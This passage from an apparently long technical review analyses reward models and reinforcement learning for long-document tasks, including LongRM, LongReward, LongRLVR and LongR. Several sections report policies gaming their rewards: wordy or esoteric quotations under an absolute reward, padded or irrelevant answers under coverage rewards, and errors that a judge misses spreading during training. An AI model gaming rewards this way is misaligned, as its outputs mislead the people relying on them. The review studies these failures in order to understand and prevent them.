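The vote also depends on the scorers making different mistakes. If each were right 70 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 84 percent of the time. But Xu and colleagues found that a majority of three judges rarely beat the best of the three. Tang and colleagues describe the scorers in the vote as receiving c, the symbol they otherwise use for the full context. If the scorers read the full text, they may all miss the same note, and this stage loses the protection that the first stage got from using short texts.

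### Before and after

Tang and colleagues trained existing generative reward models and general language models in this way. The table gives percentage scores for four of them. The pair columns weight each task by its number of pairs and exclude the ranking items, whose scores are unreliable.

| Model | Long-RewardBench, before → after | Pairs only, before → after | RewardBench (short), before → after |
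|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 27.5 → 43.7 | 40.2 → 59.1 | 84.4 → 84.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 → 43.9 | 40.9 → 60.6 | 81.5 → 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0 → 40.5 | 47.0 → 60.3 | 70.6 → 73.1 |
| Selene-Mini-8B | 32.8 → 37.8 | 56.7 → 63.0 | 82.1 → 82.4 |

The gains on pairs are large, but about half of the gain for Con-J and Qwen3-8B only brought them up to 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. A model can reach that score by learning to give a usable verdict, without getting any better at reading. Selene-Mini started above 50 percent and gained 6 points, far less than the others.

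The results by length support this reading:

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J, before | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Con-J, after | 65.4 | 55.4 | 54.8 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 73.9 |
| Selene-Mini, before | 58.0 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Selene-Mini, after | 64.1 | 53.4 | 63.0 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 81.7 |

Con-J didn't improve at 4K or 8K. Between 16K and 64K, it rose from far below chance to roughly chance, as would happen if it had learned to answer without learning to judge. At 128K, it rose well above chance, but the pairs at that length seem to be easy.

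Selene-Mini's rise from 57.0 to 81.7 percent at 128K is the best sign of a real improvement in judging, but it could also come from giving usable verdicts more often. Before training, a model that gave a usable verdict 70 percent of the time and was right in 82 percent of those cases would also have scored about 57 percent. Publishing the share of usable verdicts before and after training would show how much each model learned about judging.

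The training mostly preserved accuracy on short texts. Qwen3-8B was the exception, with the largest losses on reasoning (81.1 to 75.9 percent) and difficult chat (64.9 to 59.0 percent). Tang and colleagues suggest that this happened because it already scored high and is sensitive to a change of domain. The high starting score is a weak explanation, because Con-J and Selene-Mini started higher and lost almost nothing.

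### Matching Gemini 2.5 Pro

Tang and colleagues also report that their trained 8-billion-parameter model matches Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did so on this test, but Gemini did badly. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 43.9 percent and Gemini 40.9, while the stated chance level is 37.5. On pairs alone, they scored 60.6 and 59.5 percent, a difference well within chance for 1,000 pairs.

Before training, the discriminative models scored higher than any of these, but training raised their overall scores by only 2 to 3 points. GRM-Llama3-8B went from 47.6 to 50.5 percent and Skywork-Reward-V2 from 50.1 to 52.4. On pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2 rose only from 71.9 to 72.1 percent. Tang and colleagues' released code trains discriminative models only in the second stage, with the Bradley-Terry loss on the preferred and rejected responses.

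They say the gains were small because strong models had little room to improve and discriminative models need more data. The second reason is plausible, since only about 7 percent of the examples in that stage come from the long-context set. Discriminative models may also have gained little because they return a number whatever the input, so they had no format errors to correct. This would explain the small gains if much of the generative models' improvement came from correcting format errors.

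### Stretching the context window

A reward model can fail on a long document because the document doesn't fit in the model's context window, the longest input it can process. Con-J's window is about 32,000 tokens. Tang and colleagues compared two conventional ways of extending it to 128,000.

One of them, YaRN, changes how the model represents positions. Many transformers use rotary position embeddings, which rotate parts of a token's internal representation by an angle that depends on its position. For a token at position m, the i-th pair of numbers turns by

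m · θᵢ

so the attention between tokens at positions m and n depends on the distance m − n. A model trained on 32,000 tokens has never encountered the angles that correspond to greater distances. Position interpolation divides every position by 4, which brings a text of 128,000 tokens into the familiar range but also squeezes neighbouring tokens together. YaRN is a refinement from 2023. It leaves the fast-turning pairs mostly alone, because they distinguish neighbouring tokens, and compresses the slow-turning ones.

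The other approach was ordinary fine-tuning on long inputs, which Tang and colleagues made by lengthening training examples with empty padding or cutting them to the target length. This is a weak baseline because empty padding gives the model no distractor text to ignore, and cutting a document can remove the evidence that justified the label.

Both approaches improved Con-J's scores on long contexts somewhat and lowered its accuracy on RewardBench considerably. At 128K, Tang and colleagues also saw a strong bias related to length. Extending the window lets the model take in page 171 but doesn't train it to use that page when comparing A and B. LongRM's training also extends the window, with sequences of up to 131,072 tokens. Its advantage could therefore come from the verdicts, the realistic padding or the short examples mixed in, and the comparison doesn't show which.

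### Preference pairs from long and not so long texts

The preference pairs that Zhang and colleagues built with LongReward could also serve as training data. The documents are mainly in English and Chinese and come from nine domains, and GLM-4 wrote one question for each. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so a reward model can't learn to favor whichever model usually writes better. Zhang and colleagues also built pairs in which the preferred response is always GLM-4's and the other is a smaller model's. These pairs take far fewer resources to make, but a reward model could label them correctly by recognizing GLM-4's style.

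LongReward's pairs contain only the best and worst of ten responses. This is a drawback for training a reward model, which often has to choose between two responses that both look good. Pairs of the second- and third-best responses would be better training data for that, but their labels would be less reliable.

Other datasets with similar aims use much shorter texts. In *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) offer 33,000 training pairs for what they call long-context generation. The pairs cover questions answered from web passages, restaurant descriptions based on structured data, and summaries of BBC articles. OpenAI's o3 compared the two responses in each pair on hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and attribution, with the most weight on the first two. The majority of three verdicts became the label. The reward model trained on these pairs takes at most 4,096 tokens,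 or about six pages.

That model chose the labelled response in 85.9 percent of test pairs, compared with 78.1 percent for the best existing reward model. The test labels also come from o3, so the figure measures agreement with o3. On 300 pairs, o3 agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81 percent of the time. If the reward model's disagreements with o3 were unrelated to o3's disagreements with people, the reward model would agree with people about

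0.859 × 0.81 + 0.141 × 0.19 = 0.72

of the time. Adding the 33,000 pairs to 50,000 general ones raised accuracy on the same test from 74.0 to 86.0 percent and left RewardBench slightly higher, at 86.1 percent instead of 85.4. So training on answers from supplied text need not make a reward model worse at other things.

### Small datasets can teach a criterion

Relatively few training pairs may be enough to change what a reward model prefers. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to label 4,000 pairs made from a question-answering dataset. Their discriminative models scored 70.0 to 75.2 percent on ContextualJudgeBench, while the best general-purpose one they tested, trained on 80,000 pairs, scored 59.7 percent. Their models beat all the others even when trained on only 1,000 pairs.

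Most of the gain came from refusals and conciseness. The largest model preferred a refusal for 81.6 percent of unanswerable questions, compared with 23.2 percent for the best general model, and still preferred an answer for 92.4 percent of answerable ones. Its average over the two splits was 87 percent. A judge that could not see the passages would average about 50 percent, so the model evidently uses them. Its accuracy on completeness hardly changed for questions and was 4 points lower for summaries. Coman and colleagues selected pairs for relevance, factual accuracy and correct refusals, but not separately for completeness.

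Accuracy fell to between 52.3 and 56.9 percent when the same models were trained without the passages. The pairs in that test were also chosen without using factual accuracy, so the missing passages may not account for the whole drop.

On another benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, the RAGferee models did worse than general reward models, and they did better without the passages than with them. The largest scored 61.5 percent with the passages and 67.9 percent without. Coman and colleagues think this is because the benchmark rewards general quality more than use of the passages. That may be partly right, but the general models lost 3 to 5 points without the passages, so the passages do contain useful information. The RAGferee models may instead have learned a strict standard that suits one benchmark better than the other.

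### Data from 2026

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, September 2026) describes a legal dataset that addresses the assumption about padding. The researchers started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they built three contexts with the supporting passage and nine distractors, and three with ten distractors and no supporting passage. They took no distractors from the same topic section as the evidence, so a distractor was unlikely to contain the answer by accident. This also excluded the most confusing distractors. In the water company example, the equivalent would be to remove everything else about maintenance.

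Four models answered the questions from these contexts, and an LLM judge labeled the responses, which yielded 1,220 pairs. At first, training on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model only from 59.3 to 61.9 percent on the legal test. The model's score for a response was based on the probability it gave the response's words, and such scores are sensitive to length. If the score is a sum of log-probabilities, a 10-token refusal at −1 per token scores −10, while a 60-token answer at −0.5 per token scores −30, so the refusal scores higher even though each token of the answer is more likely.

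Franzone and colleagues divided scores by length when evaluating the legal pairs, but the training loss still used sums that were not divided by length. They then rewrote refusals and worse responses to match the length and structure of good answers, and accuracy rose to 81.8 percent. Part of this gain may come from the model recognising the rewritten text, since the new refusals follow templates. Results on American law are mixed. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, their best-trained version of this model scored 70.4 percent, up from 54.2 percent when it almost always answered yes. Larger models gained at most 3 points.

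In *LRBench and Judge-R1*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide a far larger collection, with more than 100,000 annotated instances from medicine, law and academic reviewing. The labels mark violations of six principles, including factual consistency and groundedness. They also used reinforcement learning to train a judge to search over several turns before deciding, and it did better than judges that had to answer in a single turn. In a 200-page report, a judge that can search again after finding the table is more likely to find the note.

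Several datasets for training policies could be adapted to train reward models. *LongRLVR* has 46,000 questions about books, scientific papers and code of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, with the evidence for each answer marked. KeyChain-15K, one of the datasets compared in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, has about 15,000 questions, each with a context of 16,000 tokens and an answer that depends on several passages. Neither dataset has preference labels, but a developer could sample responses to the *LongRLVR* questions and have a strong model judge them, using the marked evidence as LongRM's critical chunks.

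LongPO makes preference pairs without a judge. The model answers once from a short extract and once from the long document, and LongPO labels the answer from the extract as better. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) applies this method to long PDF files. The label is right as long as the model struggles with long texts. When a better model answers correctly from both, training on the pair teaches only a preference for one wording over another, or even for answers that omit information found only in the rest of the document.

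### What synthetic labels leave out

All the methods that judge a short extract need questions that a few passages can answer. This excludes claims that a report never mentions something and claims that depend on a whole book, which made up nearly half of those that annotators analysed for NoCha. A training set without such claims doesn't train a reward model to judge them, and a benchmark built the same way doesn't test whether it can.

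Filtering makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it probably also removes many responses that are hard to tell apart, and a trained policy produces more of those as it improves. Tang and colleagues drop pairs on which the scorers disagree, and LongRLVR keeps only questions that its judge rates above 9 out of 10. Franzone and colleagues discard ties, which leaves 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons.

The labels also don't record how readers weigh one fault against another. A person who knows the water company might forgive a missing cause but not a wrong figure, while an engineer might care most about the causes. LongRM's labels reflect a scoring guide and the judgments of the models that applied it. OpenGenAlign has 300 human comparisons, and LongReward was tested on 464 pairs. Tang and colleagues report no such check for LongRM's training labels, although its documents are the longest of the three.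 People could do one at modest cost by labelling a few hundred padded examples from documents they already know.

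## What happened when models were trained on these rewards

A reward model that usually picks the better of two finished answers may still work poorly in training, because the policy changes in whatever way raises its scores. The first training runs on long documents used LongReward.

### Preference training with LongReward

Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, on questions and answers that GLM-4 had written based on 10,000 documents. They then used DPO to train each model on the best and worst of its own ten answers to each question, as scored by LongReward. For comparison, they also trained the models on pairs chosen by the blind reward model and on pairs in which GLM-4's answer was always marked as preferred.

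GPT-4o rated the trained models' answers by comparing them with reference answers. The scores are out of 100, and the last column is the plain average of the other four.

| Model and source of the pairs | LongBench-Chat | One document | Several documents | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before DPO | 69.8 | 66.1 | 44.5 | 39.6 | 55.0 |
| Blind reward model | 67.4 | 65.0 | 49.6 | 42.7 | 56.2 |
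| GLM-4's answers preferred | 70.6 | 67.8 | 46.2 | 40.3 | 56.2 |
| LongReward | 72.6 | 67.8 | 55.8 | 43.2 | 59.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, before DPO | 64.8 | 68.4 | 50.9 | 42.1 | 56.6 |
| Blind reward model | 66.6 | 67.5 | 57.4 | 48.2 | 59.9 |
| GLM-4's answers preferred | 68.2 | 67.8 | 58.0 | 47.8 | 60.5 |
| LongReward | 69.2 | 71.9 | 58.8 | 48.5 | 62.1 |

LongReward gave the best or tied-best result in every column. But training on blind scores produced a quarter of LongReward's average gain for Llama (1.2 of 4.9 points) and 60 percent for GLM (3.3 of 5.5). These averages give LongBench-Chat, which has only 50 questions, the same weight as each of the other columns, which have 750 or 800. Without LongBench-Chat, training on blind scores produced 43 percent of the gain for Llama and 66 percent for GLM.

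The results differed greatly by task. On summaries, training on blind scores produced nearly all of the gain, 3.1 of 3.6 points for Llama and 6.1 of 6.4 for GLM. On questions about one document, it made both models slightly worse, and only LongReward raised both by more than a point. This is roughly what one would expect if training on blind scores improved style and organisation. GPT-4o, which rated the answers without the document, may also have rewarded style in summaries, whereas questions about one document more often have answers that are simply right or wrong.

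Some of the gain may come from the training procedure itself rather than from the scores. Zhang and colleagues could have measured how much by training on randomly labelled pairs, but they report no such run. They also report only one result per setting, so differences of a point or less mean little.

The training did not hurt performance on short prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama's score rose from 12.4 to 14.2 percent and GLM's from 12.5 to 15.4 percent.

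### Fewer errors per statement, more per answer

To measure faithfulness, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini split answers to 260 questions into small factual statements and check each one against retrieved passages. After training with LongReward, a larger share of the statements had support. The answers also contained about half as many statements again. Multiplying the average number of statements by the unsupported share gives a rough count of errors per answer:

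| Model | Statements per answer | Unsupported (%) | Unsupported per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 21.8 | 8.1 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 32.9 | 7.2 | 2.35 |
| GLM-4-9B, before | 18.4 | 8.6 | 1.58 |
| GLM-4-9B, after | 28.1 | 6.4 | 1.79 |

So the error rate fell while the number of errors rose, by about 34 percent for Llama and 13 percent for GLM. (The product of two averages is only an estimate, since long answers may have a different error rate from short ones.)

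Whether this is an improvement depends on how the answer will be used. Llama's 11 additional statements came with about 0.6 more errors, which is acceptable for someone who wants a broad overview and will check the important points, but not for someone who will copy the whole answer into a contract. The trained models would probably do worse under the FACTS Grounding rule, which fails an answer for a single unsupported claim. If errors occurred independently across statements, the share of answers with no unsupported statement would drop from 16 to 9 percent for Llama and from 19 to 16 percent for GLM.

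LongReward's formula encourages this trade, since extra supported sentences dilute the errors in the faithfulness score.

The human comparison suggests that the longer answers were mostly better, not just padded. Two of the researchers compared the trained and untrained Llama on the 50 LongBench-Chat questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's answer on 27 questions (54 percent) and the untrained model's on 4 (8 percent), and rated the other 19 (38 percent) as ties. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such comparisons. On faithfulness, the trained model won 32 percent of the time and lost 4 percent. On completeness, it won 26 percent and lost 10 percent, the highest loss rate of the four qualities, even though its answers were longer.

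The raters did not compare LongReward's model with the one trained on blind scores, so their judgments can't show how much of the improvement they noticed depended on the scorer reading the document.

### Choosing training answers with LongRM

Tang and colleagues used their long-context reward model to choose fine-tuning data, a simpler method than reinforcement learning. A model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 questions about texts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the reward model picked one answer from each pair, and the researchers fine-tuned the first model on the chosen answers. They compared the reward model before and after training with LongRM's method.

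| Writing model | LongBench, untrained | Answers chosen by the ordinary reward model | Answers chosen by LongRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.97 | 34.56 | 35.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.81 | 37.54 | 38.01 |

The trained models scored 0.9 and 0.2 points higher than the untrained ones. About half of Llama's gain came from the benchmark's synthetic tasks, and its score on questions about several documents fell slightly, from 18.73 to 18.55, even though it was trained on such questions. Choosing between two answers by the same model leaves little room for improvement, so small gains don't mean that LongRM chose badly.

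The ordinary reward model is also a weak baseline. For Llama it was Con-J, which had scored between 1 and 19 percent on Long-RewardBench's pairs at these lengths, apparently because it seldom gave a usable verdict, so its choices may have been close to random. If so, LongRM's advantage could come from returning a readable score, which also explains much of its gain on the benchmark. There is better evidence that fine-tuning directly on the dataset's answers lowered the model's scores as training went on, a decline that selecting from the model's own answers avoided.

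### Rewarding the final answer

LongReward and LongRM scored a fixed set of answers before training. In online reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers at every step and the reward scores them. If some kind of wrong answer scores highly, the policy will produce more of it, and those answers will keep scoring highly.

*QwenLong-L1*, from Alibaba in May 2025, was an early large training run of this kind. Its reward is the higher of two scores, one for an exact match with the reference answer and one from an LLM judge.

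Exact match can almost never accept a wrong answer unless the reference is wrong, so the risk of accepting one lies mostly with the judge, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, but not the document or the policy's reasoning. It is instructed to decide whether the two answers are equivalent without trying to solve the problem.

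One test question asks how much a company's new bonds cost it in the first year. The filings give a discount of $7.5 million, expenses of $0.9 million and 8 percent interest on $300 million, for a total of $32.4 million. Any response that ends in 32.4 counts as correct under this rule, including one that took the interest from a different set of bonds and reached the right total by luck.

The training algorithm can magnify a judge's mistakes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a question and rates each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

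A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If k of G answers get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, each rewarded answer has

A = √( (G − k) / k )

When four of eight answers are right, each right answer gets A = 1. If all eight are wrong and the judge accepts one by mistake, that answer gets A = √7, or about 2.6. So a false acceptance does the most damage on the hardest questions. A judge that accepted only 2 percent of wrong answers would still make this mistake at least once in about 15 percent of all-wrong groups.

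In *QwenLong-L1*, training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on seven sets of questions about documents from 64.2 to 68.3 percent, and a 32-billion-parameter model's from 65.6 to 70.7. About 3 of the larger model's 5 points came from a preparatory stage, in which it learned to imitate 5,300 worked solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning added the other 2, but the test had about 2,000 questions, so a difference of that size could be partly chance.

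The researchers scored these tests by the same rule as in training, but with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 as judge. Answers that would pass only because of the small judge's errors should therefore not have counted. The rule checks only the final answer, so the results don't show whether the reasoning was faithful to the document.

The researchers also counted passages in which a model appears to consult the text, with phrases such as "Let me look through the provided text". These passages became more common during reinforcement learning as scores rose. They also became more common when models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but scores did not rise with them. A model could therefore easily satisfy a reward for visible signs of reading without reading any better.

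The successor, *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), adds a pipeline for making harder questions, changes to reinforcement learning intended to keep it stable across tasks, and a memory that lets a model work through texts too long for its input. On tasks of 1 to 4 million tokens, the trained model with this memory scored 15.3 points higher than the same model before training, reading in a single pass. It scored 9.5 points higher than the earlier model with the same kind of memory, which is the fairer comparison.

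### Why the final answer teaches little about finding evidence

*Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer gives limited guidance when success depends on finding evidence in a long text. *LongRLVR* makes this argument mathematically. The policy lists the passages it considers relevant before it answers, and the paper analyzes how strongly the answer's reward pushes the policy to list each one.

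Take a question that needs g passages, and suppose the policy selects passage j with probability pⱼ = σ(sⱼ), independently of the others. Training adjusts the numbers sⱼ. If the answer earns an extra reward δ only when all g passages are selected, and a base reward μ otherwise, the expected reward is

E[r] = μ + δ · p₁ · p₂ · … · p_g = μ + δq

Since the derivative of σ(s) is σ(s) · (1 − σ(s)), the push on passage j is

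∂E[r] / ∂sⱼ = δ · q · (1 − pⱼ)

For a single passage with p = 0.3, the push is 0.21δ. For the four passages in the water company's report, each with p = 0.3, q is 0.0081 and the push falls to 0.0057δ, about 1/37 as much. A response that finds the note on page 171 gets no reward unless it also finds the other three passages.

With GRPO, the chance that at least one response in a group of eight selects all four passages is about 6 percent. In the other 94 percent of groups, assuming no lucky guesses, every response gets the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the question.

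The general theorem doesn't require independence or an all-or-nothing reward. It says that the push on passage j is at most

pⱼ · (1 − pⱼ) · δⱼ · P(the other passages that make j useful are already selected)

where δⱼ is the most that passage j can add to the reward. The last factor is what shrinks as questions require more evidence. Adding a separate reward α for every correct passage contributes α · pⱼ · (1 − pⱼ), or 0.21α in the example, whatever happens to the other passages.

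This extra push also becomes small when pⱼ is close to zero, so the theorem's "non-vanishing" signal can still be weak for a passage that the policy almost never lists. A more serious limitation is that the theorem is only about the list. The policy can still read the whole document when it writes its answer, so it could use the note on page 171 without having listed it. In that case the answer's reward wouldn't push the policy to improve its lists, but a poor list wouldn't hold back its answers either. The proof doesn't show how much the policy relies on its list when it answers, so the argument depends on whether rewarding the list improves the answers.

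### A reward for selecting passages

The simplest such reward would be recall, the share of the needed passages that the policy lists. A policy could get full marks by listing the entire document. *LongRLVR* therefore uses an F-score, which combines recall with precision, the share of listed passages that are needed:

F = 5 · precision · recall / (4 · precision + recall)

This version weighs recall more heavily than precision. The total reward is 1 + F for a correct answer and 0.1 · F for a wrong one. *LongRLVR* cuts every document into 64 passages. If the water company's report were cut this way, its four relevant pages would fall in four different passages, with these results:

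| Passages listed | F | Reward, answer right | Reward, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four needed | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| The four needed and four others | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.08 |
| Two of the four | 0.56 | 1.56 | 0.06 |
| All 64 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Even very small rewards for wrong answers affect training, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group. When all eight answers are wrong, their rewards differ only because of small differences in F, and the division gives these as much influence as larger ones.

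The researchers trained three models on the same questions with and without this reward. The table gives accuracy in percent on three tests of long-context questions.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Answer reward only | With passage reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | RULER-QA | 75.20 | 73.17 | 88.90 |
| | LongBench v2 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| | LongReason | 73.55 | 72.33 | 78.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | RULER-QA | 65.00 | 66.90 | 78.67 |
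| | LongBench v2 | 33.0 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| | LongReason | 66.45 | 69.27 | 79.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RULER-QA | 62.77 | 67.80 | 80.33 |
| | LongBench v2 | 30.4 | 32.4 | 36.2 |
| | LongReason | 49.31 | 49.62 | 53.23 |

These gains are large and consistent, whereas rewarding the answer alone made the 14B model slightly worse on all three tests. On RULER-QA, the model's advantage from the passage reward grew from 9 points at 32,000 tokens to 19 points at 128,000, twice the longest length used in training. Better lists evidently went with better answers, which supports the claim that finding evidence had been the bottleneck.

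Part of the gain could come from listing evidence before answering, which the comparison models may not have done during testing. The researchers let those models reason step by step, but don't say whether the models also listed passages.

A 7B model rewarded for the list alone improved quickly on LongBench v2 at first, then got worse, while its training answers hardly improved. Making all of the passage reward conditional on a correct answer also did worse than the mixture, because the policy seldom got a reward early in training.

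The reward can only be as good as its list of the passages needed to answer each question. A language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, wrote each question from a cluster of similar passages in one document, listed the passages the answer required, and graded its own work. When trained on the best-graded question for each document, the 7B model scored 38.6 percent on LongBench v2. It scored 36.6 percent when trained on questions with middling grades and 34.8 percent when trained on the worst-graded ones.

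Clustering by similarity would be risky for the water company's report. If the note on page 171 uses the phrase "reclassified capital items", it may not end up in the cluster about maintenance spending. The question writer would then see only the table and record 60 million euros as the correct figure. A policy that found the note would be penalized both for an answer marked wrong and for listing a passage marked unneeded.

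### A reward for quotations

LongR uses no marked passages. Yu and colleagues instruct the policy to quote from the document in square brackets as it reasons, and a fixed language model, the verifier, scores each quotation. The score of a quotation s is the fraction by which the question x and document c reduce ℓ, the verifier's difficulty in predicting the quotation's words: 1 − ℓ(s | x, c) / ℓ(s). The total reward is the average quotation score, plus 2 for a correct answer and 1 for the right format.

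The table gives accuracy for two policies and three verifier sizes on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Answer and format reward only | 1.7B verifier | 4B verifier | 32B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6 | 32.8 | 34.6 | 36.2 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.7 | 30.4 | 35.1 | 35.4 | 36.1 |

Both policies scored close to chance before training, so the total gain of about 10 points is less impressive than it looks. For comparison, the officially released Qwen3-8B scores 33.0. The gain over the answer-only runs, 3 to 5 points with the 4B verifier, better measures what the quotation reward adds.

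Yu and colleagues evaluated one trained model with three random seeds, and its score ranged from 35.8 to 37.8. The 0.6-point difference between the 4B and 32B verifiers is therefore well within the noise.

*LongR* also includes the control that *LongRLVR* lacks. A policy trained with the same instruction to quote, but with no reward for its quotations, scored 31.8 percent, so the instruction alone didn't help. The gap between this control and LongR was greatest on texts of more than 128,000 tokens, where the control scored 29.6 percent and LongR 39.1 percent, although training had used texts of at most 32,000 tokens.

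For comparison, Yu and colleagues also tested the absolute reduction, ℓ(s) − ℓ(s | x, c), as a reward, and the policy clearly gamed it. This reduction is greatest for text that is hard to predict without the document. Suppose a list of obscure part numbers has an ℓ of 6.0 without the document and 3.0 with it, while the note on page 171 goes from 2.5 to 0.25. The absolute reward is higher for the part numbers (3.0 versus 2.25), but the relative reward is higher for the note (0.9 versus 0.5). Under the absolute reward, the policy tended to produce wordy or esoteric quotations, and the 8B model finished at 32.4 percent, slightly below the run with no quotation reward.

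The relative version has weaknesses too. Copying any sentence from the document makes that sentence easier to predict, so irrelevant quotations also earn some reward. In one illustration, an irrelevant but common-sense sentence scored 0.38 and the needed one 0.91. In tests with irrelevant names, figures and facts placed in the same document, the needed sentence always scored higher, by 0.25 to 0.40 on average. On a test that hides one fact in unrelated text, the policy didn't start copying long stretches. Its reasoning was about as long as the answer-only policy's, and it cited about as many irrelevant passages. But that is one of the easiest long-context tests, and a report full of similar figures would contain more irrelevant passages that look relevant.

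Averaging over quotations prevents a policy from raising its reward by quoting more, but it also removes any direct reward for complete evidence. If the table on page 38 scores 0.9 and the note on page 171 scores 0.8, quoting both lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.85. Only the reward for the correct answer then encourages the policy to look for the note, which is the problem *LongRLVR* set out to solve. The F-score in *LongRLVR* directly rewards the policy for quoting each needed passage.

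### Precision, coverage and relevance

None of these online runs rewarded the faithfulness of a full written answer. The nearest well-documented case has no supplied document. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to give long factual answers from memory, with a program that splits each answer into claims and checks them by web search. If F of an answer's T claims have support, the reward is

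r = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's)

The terms correspond to precision, coverage and relevance. Setting λ or μ to zero tests the reward without coverage or relevance. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer over the original model's. All figures are averages over six sets of questions.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
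|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and coverage (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

A reward for precision can favour short answers, because a single safe claim has a precision of 100 percent, which an answer with fifty claims almost never reaches. This happened in the preparatory stage, where the researchers fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten answers to each question and the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. In the online run that rewarded only precision, the number rose to 30.0. The "+ 1" in the formula may have helped, because it gives a single correct claim a score of only 0.5.

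The answers became less relevant. When asked who Leon Wildes is, one early model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding coverage to the reward made this worse, and GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to the original model's only 37 percent of the time. The claim counts alone would not have revealed the problem, because this run had the highest precision of all, 74.5 percent, and the fewest unsupported claims per supported claim.

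A heavier weight on coverage favours long answers with more errors because it rewards adding claims that are less likely to have support. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, adding one more claim raises the expected reward without the coverage term if that claim is at least 73 percent likely to have support. A coverage weight of λ = 0.1 lowers this threshold to 65 percent. In the run with that weight, answers had 17.0 unsupported claims, compared with 10.8 when the reward left out coverage, while precision fell by only about a point. LongReward's trained models showed a milder form of the same pattern.

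Padding is even easier with a supplied document, because a policy can copy accurate sentences from it. An answer about maintenance spending could go on to accurately describe the water company's strategy, board and reservoirs. Judging relevance takes only the question and the answer, so a judge could catch most of this padding without the compute needed to read the document. But without the document, it can't check whether a relevant answer is complete.

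Chen and colleagues took some precautions against training a policy that scores well only with the graders used in training. The original 8B model judged relevance during training, while GPT-4o did the final evaluation, and different models checked the claims. They did not have people check the results, citing cost, and they acknowledge that the policy may still have adapted to quirks of the claim-checking method.

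### When the judge misses what the policy misses

A policy can also score well without padding or odd quotations if the judge overlooks its mistakes. The formula for the best policy under a reward, given at the start in connection with DPO, multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r / β) and then rescales it. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep their original proportions, even if one contains a mistake that the judge missed.

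Suppose 60 percent of a policy's answers are correct, 20 percent contain errors that the judge catches, and 20 percent repeat the uncorrected figure of 60 million euros, which the judge accepts because it has also missed the note. Strong training removes the errors that the judge catches, so 75 percent of the remaining answers are correct. Accuracy as measured by the judge rises from 80 to 100 percent, but actual accuracy rises only from 60 to 75 percent, and the overlooked error grows from 20 to 25 percent of answers.

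The outcome is worse if the judge prefers the wrong answer. In the earlier LongReward example where the judge missed the note, response A scored 8.75 and response B scored 8.0. With β = 0.5, that difference multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.75/0.5), or about 4.5. A policy that began with three answers like B for every one like A would end with three like A for every two like B.

Several of these projects trained models closely related to the ones that supplied the training data or rewards. GLM-4 wrote the answers that Zhang and colleagues used for fine-tuning, then scored the answers their fine-tuned models produced. One of their two policies was a smaller GLM-4. A Qwen3 model wrote and graded the questions for *LongRLVR*, whose policies included two Qwen2.5 models. LongR's verifiers and policies all belong to the Qwen3 family. Related models may make the same mistakes, but none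 of these studies measured how often they do.

Using a different model for the final evaluation helps only if it also uses a different method. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count unsupported statements, but it checked each statement against retrieved passages, as LongReward had done in training. If the search returned page 38 and missed page 171 both times, both the reward and the evaluation would count the false figure as supported. The true number of errors per answer may therefore be higher than the estimates above, and training could have raised it by more than they suggest.

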